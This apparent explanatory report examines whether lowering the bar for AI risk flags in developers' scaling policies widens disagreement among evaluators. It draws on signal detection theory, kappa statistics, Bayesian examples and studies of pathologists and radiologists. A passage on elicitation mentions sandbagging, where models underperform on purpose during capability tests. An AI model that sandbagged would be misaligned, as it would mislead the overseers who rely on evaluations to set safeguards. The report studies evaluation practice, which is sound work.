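# Lowering the Bar for AI Risk Flags: Does It Widen Disagreement Among Evaluators?

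## What it means to lower the bar for a risk flag

In a scaling policy, an AI developer publishes rules that require stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break their own rules, although it is still unclear exactly what counts as a breach.

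Much of what these policies do depends on risk flags, which are formal decisions that a model's possible danger is enough to start extra safety measures. The bar for raising a flag is the level of danger, the strength of proof and the kind of evidence that a developer requires. Since 2025, developers have sometimes raised flags on weaker proof than a demonstration of danger, and on softer evidence than test scores. This may be sensible caution, but it may also make evaluators disagree more often.

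### The if-then design

Under these rules, a developer must apply a matching set of safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold (a described level of dangerous ability). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of risk, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then add misuse safeguards before release and tighten its security. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

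Anthropic's early policies worked the same way but were stricter. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is less strict. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own. Its Risk Report, due every three to six months, must still discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds.

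The evidence comes from several places:

- Automated tests, such as question sets and hacking tasks that a program can score, are quick and cheap.
- Red teams are people who try to get harmful help or harmful behaviour out of a model.
- Human trials compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. They are slow.
- Third-party assessors, organisations outside the developer, run tests of their own or review the developer's reasoning.

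OpenAI supplemented its own tests of GPT-5 with outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a further step, announced in November 2026, in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company under a protocol that includes a procedure for resolving disputes.

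Far fewer people decide whether to raise a flag than evaluate the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. For most of the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final say or a veto. A published flag is therefore a single decision based on the opinions of many evaluators, and readers usually can't see how much those evaluators disagreed.

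### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means showing that a model has crossed the threshold, and ruling it out means showing that it hasn't. A policy needs a default for cases where nobody can show either.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic first used this approach, called precautionary activation, for Claude Opus 4, the same month it issued the policy. In a footnote, it warned that for "a substantial period" it might be unable to rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

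OpenAI's most prominent case came on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based the announcement on preliminary test results and expert assessments. The flag rested on this uncertainty until 1 September, when OpenAI concluded from further evidence that Astra did have the capability.

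### Three ways to lower the bar

A developer can lower the bar for a risk flag in three ways. It can set a lower capability level, so that a less dangerous model triggers the flag. It can keep the level but ask for weaker proof, so that "we cannot rule it out" is enough. Or it can keep both the level and the standard of proof but accept softer evidence, such as the impressions of experts who have spent time with the model. These changes work quite differently, though people tend to treat them all as "being more cautious". A hypothetical model makes the differences easier to see.

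Suppose a developer worries that its model, Tern, could help novices complete a hazardous laboratory procedure. It sets the threshold at a gain of 30 percentage points in their success rate over novices who have only the internet. In a trial with 200 novices, 44 of the 100 with Tern finish the procedure, compared with 24 of the 100 without it. The measured gain is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points. Five biologists also spend a week using Tern, and afterward three are convinced that it is over the threshold.

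| Bar | What raises a flag | Tern's result | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The trial shows a gain of at least 30 points (the whole range is above 30) | 7 to 33 | No |
| Lower level | The trial shows a gain of at least 5 points | 7 to 33 | Yes |
| Weaker proof | The trial fails to rule out a gain of 30 points | 7 to 33 | Yes |
| Softer evidence | Most of the experts judge that the gain is at least 30 points | 3 of 5 | Yes |

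The results are the same in every row, and three of the four bars produce a flag, but the flags mean different things. Under the lower level, the developer has shown that Tern gives a modest amount of help. Under the weaker proof, it has shown only that the trial was too imprecise to rule out danger. Under the softer evidence, the flag depends on a majority of one and would disappear if one biologist changed their mind.

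They also respond in opposite ways to the quality of the testing, because thin testing makes it harder to show a risk but easier to conclude that it can't be ruled out. If the developer had recruited 800 novices and seen the same success rates, the range would shrink to about 14 to 26. That rules out 30, so only the lower-level flag would remain. With only 100 novices, the range would be about 2 to 38, and only the weaker-proof flag would remain.

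Real decisions mix the three. OpenAI's August flag kept the capability level where it was, accepted weaker proof and relied partly on expert judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to classify. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation, so a forecast can count. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that the declaration and the earlier judgement can both be true. Anthropic may have accepted softer evidence for an unchanged threshold, or it may have flagged the company's trajectory instead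 of a model.

Not every change has been more cautious. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, to a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not automatically start those safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method because, it said, the science could not yet support a precise number. Developers have more clearly loosened the proof and evidence required for a flag than lowered the level that triggers one.

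### Why the tests leave so much to judgement

If test scores settled the matter, the kind of bar would matter less. Two problems keep them from settling it.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because it refused, had the wrong tools or got a poor prompt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore told testers to use versions of the model without safety training, to assume that attackers might steal the model or use prompts to get around its restrictions, and to consider what realistic attackers could gain from further training, expert prompting and added software. Even so, a score shows only what the testers got out of the model with the effort they made. When METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, tested OpenAI's o3 model, it expected more elicitation to bring higher scores,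 according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

That weakens the two kinds of claim unequally. A success is good evidence of ability however little effort went into it, but a failure is good evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard enough, and what counts as enough is a judgement call. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For such a model, OpenAI's framework allows testers to use a conservative upper bound on its true ability, which somebody has to choose. If the Tern trial used a badly prompted version, its 20 points are closer to a minimum than a best guess, and two competent evaluators could add very different amounts to them.

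The other problem is saturated tests, on which models score so high that the results no longer separate safer models from more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. They don't support a strong argument that the risk is high either, because knowing the answers is not the same as being able to produce a weapon. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies finish.

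The Astra case went better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra produced working attacks on both. Expert-led evidence can therefore be strong when it includes a working attack that a colleague can rerun. But an announcement might use the same term, "expert assessment", for such an attack and for an expert's feeling that a model seems capable.

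### What evaluators can disagree about

Evaluators can disagree about how dangerous the model is. One might think Tern's true gain is 10 points while another thinks it is 35. Better tests should, in principle, bring them closer together. Tern's threshold is a number, but real thresholds are worded with terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so two people who agree the gain is 20 points can still disagree about whether that is significant help. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

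Evaluators can also disagree about whether the evidence shows that Tern is over the line. Two evaluators might both suspect it is, while one of them thinks a trial on volunteers is weak evidence about determined attackers. More data of the same kind won't help, because they disagree about what such data can prove. In its current policy, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" for safety, where earlier versions listed specific controls. The company concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

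Evaluators can also disagree about what should be done. Two of them may accept that nobody can rule the capability out, yet one would delay the release while the other would add filters and go ahead. Responding to a flag can hold up work and use a lot of computing power, which makes this disagreement sharper. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the August decision the company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and that much of it was still on hold eleven days later. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. An evaluator who thinks that is too much may be tempted to call the evidence weak when they really object to the response.

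A yes-or-no flag records none of this. Two evaluators can vote the same way for incompatible reasons, or vote differently even though they agree about the danger.

### The question

Does lowering the bar increase pairwise disagreement among a fixed group of evaluators assessing a fixed series of models? Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two evaluators picked at random give opposite answers on whether to flag the same case.

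One answer is that lowering the bar does widen disagreement. Evaluators can check whether a model has shown an ability, but to judge whether the ability can be ruled out, they have to imagine what a better-equipped attacker might do, and they imagine different things.

A rival answer is that lowering the bar only shifts disagreement to earlier models, because evaluators split over models near the bar, wherever it is. All five biologists might agree that nobody has shown a 30-point gain for Tern, but split three to two over whether anyone can rule it out. If Tern's more capable successor would have split them under the strict bar but gets a unanimous flag under the loose one, the total amount of disagreement is unchanged and just occurs one model earlier. Someone who compared the two bars on Tern alone would wrongly conclude that the loose one widens disagreement.

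The last possibility is that lowering the bar changes what the biologists disagree about. They may stop arguing over whether Tern is dangerous and start arguing over how much doubt should trigger a flag, or which safeguards doubt alone can justify. The number of split votes could then stay the same or even fall, while the biologists disagree about questions that further testing of the model cannot settle.

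## What theory predicts about disagreement near a threshold

Signal detection theory is a branch of statistics about deciding whether something is present when readings contain errors. It gives a simple way to compare the rival answers. Suppose every AI model has a true level of danger. Each evaluator's reading is that level plus their own error, and they flag the model if the reading is above the bar. Two evaluators disagree about a model when the bar falls between their readings. How often that happens depends on how far apart their readings tend to be and how many models lie near the bar.

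Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, applied this idea to doctors by drawing a curve for the chance that a doctor calls a patient ill at each level of severity. The chance is low for mild cases, high for severe ones, and in the middle range near the dividing line. The same kind of curve can describe how evaluators judge AI models.

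### From one model to many

Suppose a share p of a large group of evaluators flags a model. If two evaluators are picked at random, the chance that the first flags it and the second doesn't is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so pairwise disagreement is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% when one evaluator in ten dissents and peaks at 50% when the group splits evenly.

Small panels disagree more than the formula predicts, because an evaluator can't be paired with themselves. The five biologists who split three to two over the hypothetical model Tern make ten pairs. Six of those pairs disagree, which is 60%, while the formula gives 48%.

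If evaluators' errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), disagreement falls off quickly with distance from the bar. Half of all pairs of evaluators disagree about a model exactly at the bar. When a model's true danger is one standard deviation of evaluator error from the bar, 27% of pairs disagree, and at two standard deviations about 4% do. Evaluators could be badly wrong about how dangerous a very weak or very strong model is and still vote the same way.

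To calculate the disagreement rate for a set of models, one averages 2p(1 − p) across them. Putting the overall share of flags into the formula gives the wrong answer when p varies between models. In an example from Uebersax, if every case has a 70% chance of a positive verdict, pairs disagree 42% of the time. If half the cases have a 50% chance and the other half a 90% chance, the overall share of positive verdicts is still 70%, but pairs disagree only 34% of the time.

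### Moving the bar

As an example, suppose that evaluators' readings of a large set of models follow a normal distribution, with 80% of the variation coming from true differences between the models and 20% from each evaluator's own error. Any two evaluators' readings then have a correlation of 0.8. Both evaluators use the same bar, and the table shows what happens as it moves down.

| Bar, relative to the average reading | Share each evaluator flags | Pairs that split | If one flags, the other does too | If one doesn't flag, the other doesn't either | Kappa |
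|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 2.6% | 43% | 99% | 0.42 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 12% | 62% | 93% | 0.54 |
| At the average | 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84% | 12% | 93% | 62% | 0.54 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 97.7% | 2.6% | 99% | 43% | 0.42 |

The middle row is the easiest to check by hand. When the bar is at the average, the chance that both readings are above it is 1/4 + arcsin(0.8)/2π, or about 0.398. The chance that both are below it is the same, which leaves about 0.205 for split votes. The other rows need a computer or a table of the two-variable normal distribution.

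Lowering the bar from two standard deviations above the average to the average makes split votes about eight times as common. Lowering it further makes them rarer, because evaluators increasingly agree that a model should get a flag. A developer could nearly eliminate disagreement by flagging almost everything, but the flags would then be useless for telling models apart.

In this simple model, disagreement grows as the bar moves toward the ability level of most AI systems, so even here a lower bar doesn't always widen disagreement. A threshold that developers wrote for abilities well beyond today's systems starts far above that level, and lowering it will usually bring it closer, at least for a while.

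This depends on evaluators making most of their mistakes about models near the bar. Uebersax also considered a cruder curve with only two levels, which is roughly what happens if carelessness causes most errors. If every evaluator has a 20% chance of getting any model wrong, however obvious the case, then 32% of pairs of evaluators will disagree about each model, wherever the bar is set.

### Why kappa goes the other way

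In the top three rows of the table, split votes become more common as the bar comes down, but kappa also rises. Kappa is meant to measure agreement, so its rise appears to show the evaluators agreeing more.

Lowering the bar can reduce raw agreement while raising kappa, because kappa corrects for chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two evaluators would agree if they flagged models at random but at their usual rates. At the highest bar, two evaluators agree on 97.4% of models. But each flags only 2.3% of models, so they would agree on 95.6% by chance. Their actual agreement is only slightly higher, and kappa is 0.42. When the bar is at the average, they agree on only 79.5% of models, but chance agreement falls to 50%, so kappa is 0.59.

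This can make kappa low in real data even when raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 of the eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the agreements to 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" ratings raised kappa to 0.77, with the same 88% agreement. In an example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero.

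Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different single statistic, but they also describe an earlier proposal to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. The fourth and fifth columns of the table do this for risk flags, and they explain most of the puzzle. If one evaluator raises a flag, the chance that a colleague would disagree is 57% at the strictest bar but only 20% when the bar is at the average. The pattern reverses for decisions not to flag, which a colleague would almost never dispute at the strictest bar but would dispute one time in five at the average.

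In this example, a lower bar therefore leads to more arguments but doesn't make each flag less trustworthy. Pairwise disagreement is the better measure of whether arguments become more frequent. Kappa is a poor substitute, particularly for comparing two bars, because changing the bar changes the share of models that get flags. Uebersax also showed that very different decision processes can produce the same kappa, so it's hard to infer from kappa what the raters were doing.

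### When models keep getting stronger

The worked example assumes a fixed set of models and varies the threshold. In practice, developers test models one after another, and newer models are usually more capable, which changes the prediction.

Tern's danger, as before, is the gain in novices' success rate. If each evaluator's estimate of that gain has an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two estimates will differ by about 11 points on average. If each new model also adds 5 points to the true gain, a given pair of evaluators can expect to split over about 11/5, or a little more than two, models as the series climbs past the bar. The height of the bar doesn't appear in this calculation, so lowering it from 50 points to 30 brings the split votes four models earlier without changing their expected number.

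This is the rival answer described above, that a lower bar only moves disagreement to earlier models. It requires that progress be steady, that evaluators be equally accurate at both bars, and that the count of split votes continue until the series has passed both. If progress slows to 2 points per model around the lower bar, the expected number of split votes there rises to between five and six.

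The more specialised model that Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* has similar implications. It also places danger on a single scale, but its tests can err in only one direction. They can miss an ability that the AI system has, but they never detect one it lacks. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the true level. Bova and colleagues are mainly concerned that this estimate will be too low and that testers will be late to notice a crossed threshold.

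If two teams build their tests independently and flag a model only when a test detects the threshold level of ability, they can disagree only about models that have already crossed the threshold, because neither team can detect an ability that isn't there. They disagree when one team's tests have caught the ability and the other's haven't. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that a team flags a model at distance d past the threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), and the teams are most likely to disagree when d is about 0.69/k.

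If both teams instead flag any model that tests place within a fixed margin of the threshold, this pattern shifts down the scale by that margin. The range where they disagree stays the same width as long as the tests are as sensitive there as they are near the threshold. The teams will catch some models sooner, but some of their disputes will now be about models that haven't reached the threshold.

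### Evaluators who start with different beliefs

So far, evaluators have disagreed only because their readings contain different errors. They can also disagree because they started from different beliefs, even if they see the same evidence and make no mistakes with it. Under Bayes' rule, an evaluator converts their starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it isn't, and converts the result back to a probability.

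Suppose Ines thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is over a capability threshold, and Paul thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then see a test result that is ten times more likely if the model is over the threshold than if it isn't. The result multiplies Paul's odds by ten, from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. It raises Ines's probability only to 17%.

| Total evidence | Ines | Paul | With a 50% bar | With a 10% bar |
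|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | Neither flags | Split |
| 10 times likelier if dangerous | 17% | 71% | Split | Both flag |
| 1,000 times likelier if dangerous | 95% | 99.6% | Both flag | Both flag |

With a bar of 50%, Ines and Paul split at the middle stage. Lowering the bar to 10% moves the split to the start, and they agree by the middle stage. In this table, the lower bar doesn't make the split any larger.

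To reach 50%, Paul needs evidence that is 4 times likelier if the model is dangerous than if it isn't, while Ines needs evidence that is 49 times likelier. To reach 10%, the figures are about 0.44 and 5.4. In both cases Ines needs evidence about 12 times as strong as Paul does, because his starting odds were about 12 times hers. The range of evidence on which they disagree therefore spans a factor of about 12 wherever the bar is set, and moving the bar only changes where that range begins.

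The location of the stretch can still matter a great deal. For the 10% bar, it runs from 0.44 to 5.4, which includes 1, the value for no evidence. Ines and Paul therefore disagree before anyone has run a test. They still disagree if the tests are saturated, because a result that is equally likely from a safe or a dangerous model changes neither of their minds. Under the 50% bar, they would agree not to flag after the same tests. If good evidence arrives quickly, a lower bar mostly changes when evaluators disagree. If evidence is scarce, as in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic describes for biology, the lower bar can keep them split for much longer.

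Evidence can also widen a disagreement before narrowing it. The gap between Ines and Paul starts at 18 percentage points, grows to 54 at the middle stage and falls to about 4 at the end. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians (2021)* finds that when two decision makers receive the same noisy information, the distance between them shrinks on average but can grow in a particular case.

Two evaluators with the same best guess can move apart if one holds it more firmly. Suppose one evaluator's starting view carries as much weight as 10 observations and the other's as much as 40. After 20 observations, the first gives the data two thirds of the weight and the second gives it one third. As more data arrives, both give it nearly all the weight and the difference fades. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures (2023)* identifies this kind of rise and fall in disagreement,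 with the peak at about the square root of the product of the two weights, which is 20 observations here.

The prediction also gets more complicated if danger has more than one part. Suppose a model deserves a flag only if it can help a novice both plan a procedure and fix it when it goes wrong. Paul thinks each kind of help has a 70% chance of being real, and Ines thinks each has a 30% chance. Both treat the two as independent, so Paul puts the chance that both are real at 49% and Ines puts it at 9%. With a 50% bar, neither flags the model.

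Then a study shows convincingly that models always have both abilities or neither, without showing which is true of this one. Paul and Ines both reason correctly from the study, but his probability that the model has both rises to 84%, while hers rises only to 16%, and they now split. On planning alone, Paul's probability rises from 70% to 84% and Ines's falls from 30% to 16%.

Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, proves more generally that evidence of correlation between issues can push rational people toward opposite extremes on every issue at once. Danenberg also proves that some even stronger kinds of polarisation can't come from rational learning. Whether people with polarised beliefs about each issue take opposite positions overall depends on how they combine the issues. Signal detection theory and Bova and colleagues both assume a single scale of danger, which leaves out polarisation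 across several issues.

### How costs set the bar

The bars of 50% and 10% came out of nowhere, but there is a standard way to choose one. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, each compared with having made the right decision. If the probability that the model is dangerous is q, raising a flag has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Not raising one has an expected cost of qM. Raising the flag is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to:

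q > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the bar is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the bar is 1%. Someone can therefore set a low bar because they think a miss would be terrible or extra safeguards would be little burden, even if they think danger is unlikely.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making (1980)* derived two thresholds for the probability of illness. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the higher one, and tests first in between. Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomous replication resembles this middle option, since reaching it prompts more testing.

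Evaluators with identical beliefs can disagree about whether to flag a model if they differ on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose Ines and Paul agree that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Ines thinks a miss would be three times as bad as a false alarm, so her bar for flagging is 25% and she doesn't flag it. Paul thinks a miss would be nine times as bad, so his bar is 10% and he does. Another test would end their disagreement only if it moved their shared probability below 10% or above 25%.

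A less burdensome response might help more. If the developer finds a way to make a false alarm half as bad, perhaps with monitoring that uses less computing power, Ines's bar falls to about 14% and Paul's to about 5%. Both now flag the model, although neither has changed their mind about the danger or how bad a miss would be.

This formula requires a probability of danger, but scaling policies mostly use levels of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* defends capability thresholds partly because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. An evaluator who wants to apply the formula still has to estimate the chance of harm from a given capability, and two evaluators who agree about the capability may give very different estimates.

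### When evaluators keep different bars

Rules that flag a model when danger "cannot be ruled out" rarely specify how small a probability counts as ruled out. One evaluator may flag any probability over 1%, and another only those over 10%. A developer that starts requiring less proof to flag a model may therefore end up with evaluators applying several different thresholds instead of the single one they used before.

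In the worked example, the two evaluators' readings have a correlation of 0.8. If one evaluator sets the bar one standard deviation above the average and the other sets it at the average, they disagree on 35% of models. They would disagree on 12% if both used the higher bar and 20% if both used the lower one. Better readings would hardly help, because even evaluators with identical readings would disagree whenever the reading fell between their bars, which happens for 34% of models.

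In a large group where half the evaluators keep the higher bar and half move to the lower one, randomly chosen pairs disagree about 26% of the time. That is more often than if everyone used the old bar or everyone used the new one. An assessor who measured the group at that point could easily blame the lower bar for extra disagreement caused by evaluators using different bars.

Hutchinson (1993) pointed out in *Kappa muddles together two sources of disagreement* that kappa can't separate these causes. For the two evaluators with different bars, kappa falls to about 0.30, although their readings are as closely related as before. Hutchinson preferred the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two people's underlying readings are related, regardless of where each sets the bar. It would be 0.8 in this case and in every row of the earlier table.

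The drawback of the tetrachoric correlation is that it assumes an underlying normal distribution. *Measuring Dependence between Events (2024)* describes the correlation as not a very natural measure unless something close to that distribution produced the yes-or-no answers. Evaluators could avoid the assumption by recording their probability of danger and their threshold for flagging as separate numbers.

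### When the evidence gets softer

Softer evidence can widen disagreement without any change in the bar. Suppose a developer replaces a measured result with expert impressions, and the evaluators' own errors grow from a fifth of the variation in readings to half of it. The correlation between two evaluators drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If each of them still flags the same share of models as before, split votes become more common at every bar:

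| Share each evaluator flags | Pairs that split, correlation 0.8 | Pairs that split, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 16% | 12% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |

Starting from the middle row, softening the evidence raises disagreement about as much as lowering the bar by one standard deviation. Doing both raises it from 12% to 33%. If a developer makes both changes at once, we can't tell from a rise in disagreement which one was responsible.

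The size of this effect depends on evaluators making their errors independently, which they may not do. Anything the evaluators have in common, including their mistakes, raises the correlation between their readings. If the biologists who used Tern spent the week persuading each other to see it the same way, they would disagree less often without being any more accurate.

Very poor evidence can also produce agreement. *Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network of Bayesian Decision Makers (2013)* describes simulations in which people listen only to others whose beliefs are close to their own. As the evidence became noisier, the number of camps rose and then fell. With extremely noisy evidence, everybody settled on an average of their starting beliefs. Moderately noisy evidence caused the most division. This is discouraging for expert judgement, which is probably informative enough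 to take seriously but not clear enough to settle much.

Disagreement is harder to resolve when people are unsure what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, consider two people who watch the same endless series of signals about which of two states is true. If both are certain that the signals point the right way more often than not, they will eventually agree, even if they differ over how reliable the signals are. But if both think every level of reliability is possible, including that the signals are misleading, they never fully agree. For some pairs of starting beliefs, seeing the signals is certain to increase their disagreement.

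More data doesn't fix this because it shows how often a signal appears, not what the signal indicates. Suppose 70% of experts who try a model come away alarmed. The model might be dangerous and the experts good at noticing, or it might be harmless but write so fluently that it alarms people. Surveying another thousand experts would give a more precise percentage but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

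Acemoglu and colleagues found that even a very small doubt about the reliability of evidence can prevent people from agreeing, depending on the kind of doubt. If people regard large surprises about reliability as extremely unlikely, as in a normal distribution, they come to agree as the doubt shrinks toward zero. If they consider large surprises more likely than that, agreement can fail even in the limit.

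This doubt could keep Ines and Paul, who started at 2% and 20%, from both becoming nearly certain. Suppose it means that expert impressions can never multiply either one's odds by more than five, however many experts weigh in. Ines can then reach at most about 9%, and Paul about 56%. They will stay split under a 50% bar, and just barely under a 10% bar, until someone finds evidence whose meaning they both accept, such as a working attack that each can rerun.

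## What controlled studies of raters show

The theory predicts that evaluators disagree mostly about cases near the bar, and that lowering the bar increases disagreement if it moves to a part of the scale with more cases or harder ones. Experiments in which many people judge the same cases can test both predictions. The largest come from breast cancer diagnosis, where researchers have hundreds of cases and a reference answer for each one.

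### Pathologists reading biopsies

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, recruited 115 American pathologists. The study used 240 biopsies, with one slide for each, and every pathologist diagnosed 60 of them, which gave 6,900 diagnoses. There were four categories, from mildest to most serious:

- benign tissue
- atypia, meaning abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise a woman's risk of it
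- ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts
- invasive cancer

Three experienced pathologists had already diagnosed every case separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they settled on a reference diagnosis.

The 115 pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 96% of the time for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. Atypia is in the middle of the scale, so pathologists could err in either direction, and 35% of their readings of atypia cases were too mild while 17% were too severe. The three experts' first diagnoses also matched their later consensus less often for atypia (80%) than for DCIS or invasive cancer (97% each).

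The pathologists chose among four diagnoses, but we can regroup the published counts as if they had only decided whether to flag each slide. Every row uses the same slides, pathologists and readings, so the rows differ only in where the bar for a flag is set.

| Bar for a flag | Readings that flag | Readings on the wrong side of the reference | Upper limit on pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 1.6% | 3% |
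| DCIS or worse | 42% | 10.3% | 18% |
| Atypia or worse | 61% | 16.3% | 24% |

The last column is only a rough limit because the exact rate depends on how the readings of each slide were divided. Still, errors against the reference are about ten times as common in the bottom row as in the top row.

Some of that comes from the choice of cases, since Elmore and colleagues deliberately included a lot of atypia and DCIS. With a mix that is probably closer to ordinary practice (60% benign, 7% atypia, 10% DCIS and 23% invasive cancer), the error rates would be about 2%, 5% and 11%. The gap would be smaller, but the order would be the same.

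Lowering the bar increases disagreement on some slides and reduces it on others. Of the 27 pathologists who read one atypia slide, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it DCIS. With the bar at invasive cancer, none of them would flag it. With the bar at DCIS, 31% of pairs would disagree about whether to flag it, and with the bar at atypia, 46% would. On another slide, 28 of 29 pathologists saw invasive cancer and one saw DCIS, so 7% of pairs would disagree with the bar at invasive cancer and none would at the two lower bars.

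This partly fits the rival answer, under which disagreement moves from severe cases to milder ones. But here the lower bar adds more disagreement over milder cases than it removes over severe ones. Pathologists find it much harder to tell benign tissue from atypia than DCIS from invasive cancer, so they make more mistakes at the lower bar.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In breast screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall resembles a precautionary flag, since the radiologist hasn't found cancer but isn't willing to rule it out.

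Radiologists set very different bars for recalling women for further tests. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, had 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Individual radiologists recalled between 15% and 66% of the women without cancer. The two at the extremes must have disagreed about at least 51% of those women, even if they perceived the mammograms similarly.

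Radiologists who caught more cancers also tended to recall more healthy women, as we'd expect if they differed in their thresholds for recall and not only in skill. *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of diagnostic mammography* links more recent training and more biopsy experience to the same combination, and attributes it to a lower threshold.

The spread is also wide among pairs of experienced readers who settle difficult cases together. Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013), in *Arbitration of round masses*, gave six such pairs the same 36 mammograms, which had all already gone to arbitration. The pairs recalled between 39% and 81% of the women, and all six agreed on only a third of the cases. They differed in what they saw and in how much weight they gave to factors such as the woman's age.

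Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covered 401,682 women in the English screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without knowing the other's decision. They agreed most often when both usually recalled few women, and least often when both usually recalled many. Quinn and colleagues think high-recall readers differ in which extra women they recall because most of those women don't have cancer. Kappa showed no clear pattern, which fits the earlier warning about using it to compare bars.

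This is fairly good evidence that lower bars go with more disagreement. It isn't proof, because nobody told the readers which bar to use, and readers who recall many women may also be less consistent.

The same data suggest that more disagreement doesn't necessarily make each recall less trustworthy. The two readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at their first screening and 2.8% at later ones. Yet if one reader recalled a woman, the chance that the other did too was about 65% at first screenings and 63% at later ones. The comparison is imperfect because at later screenings readers can check for changes since the last mammogram.

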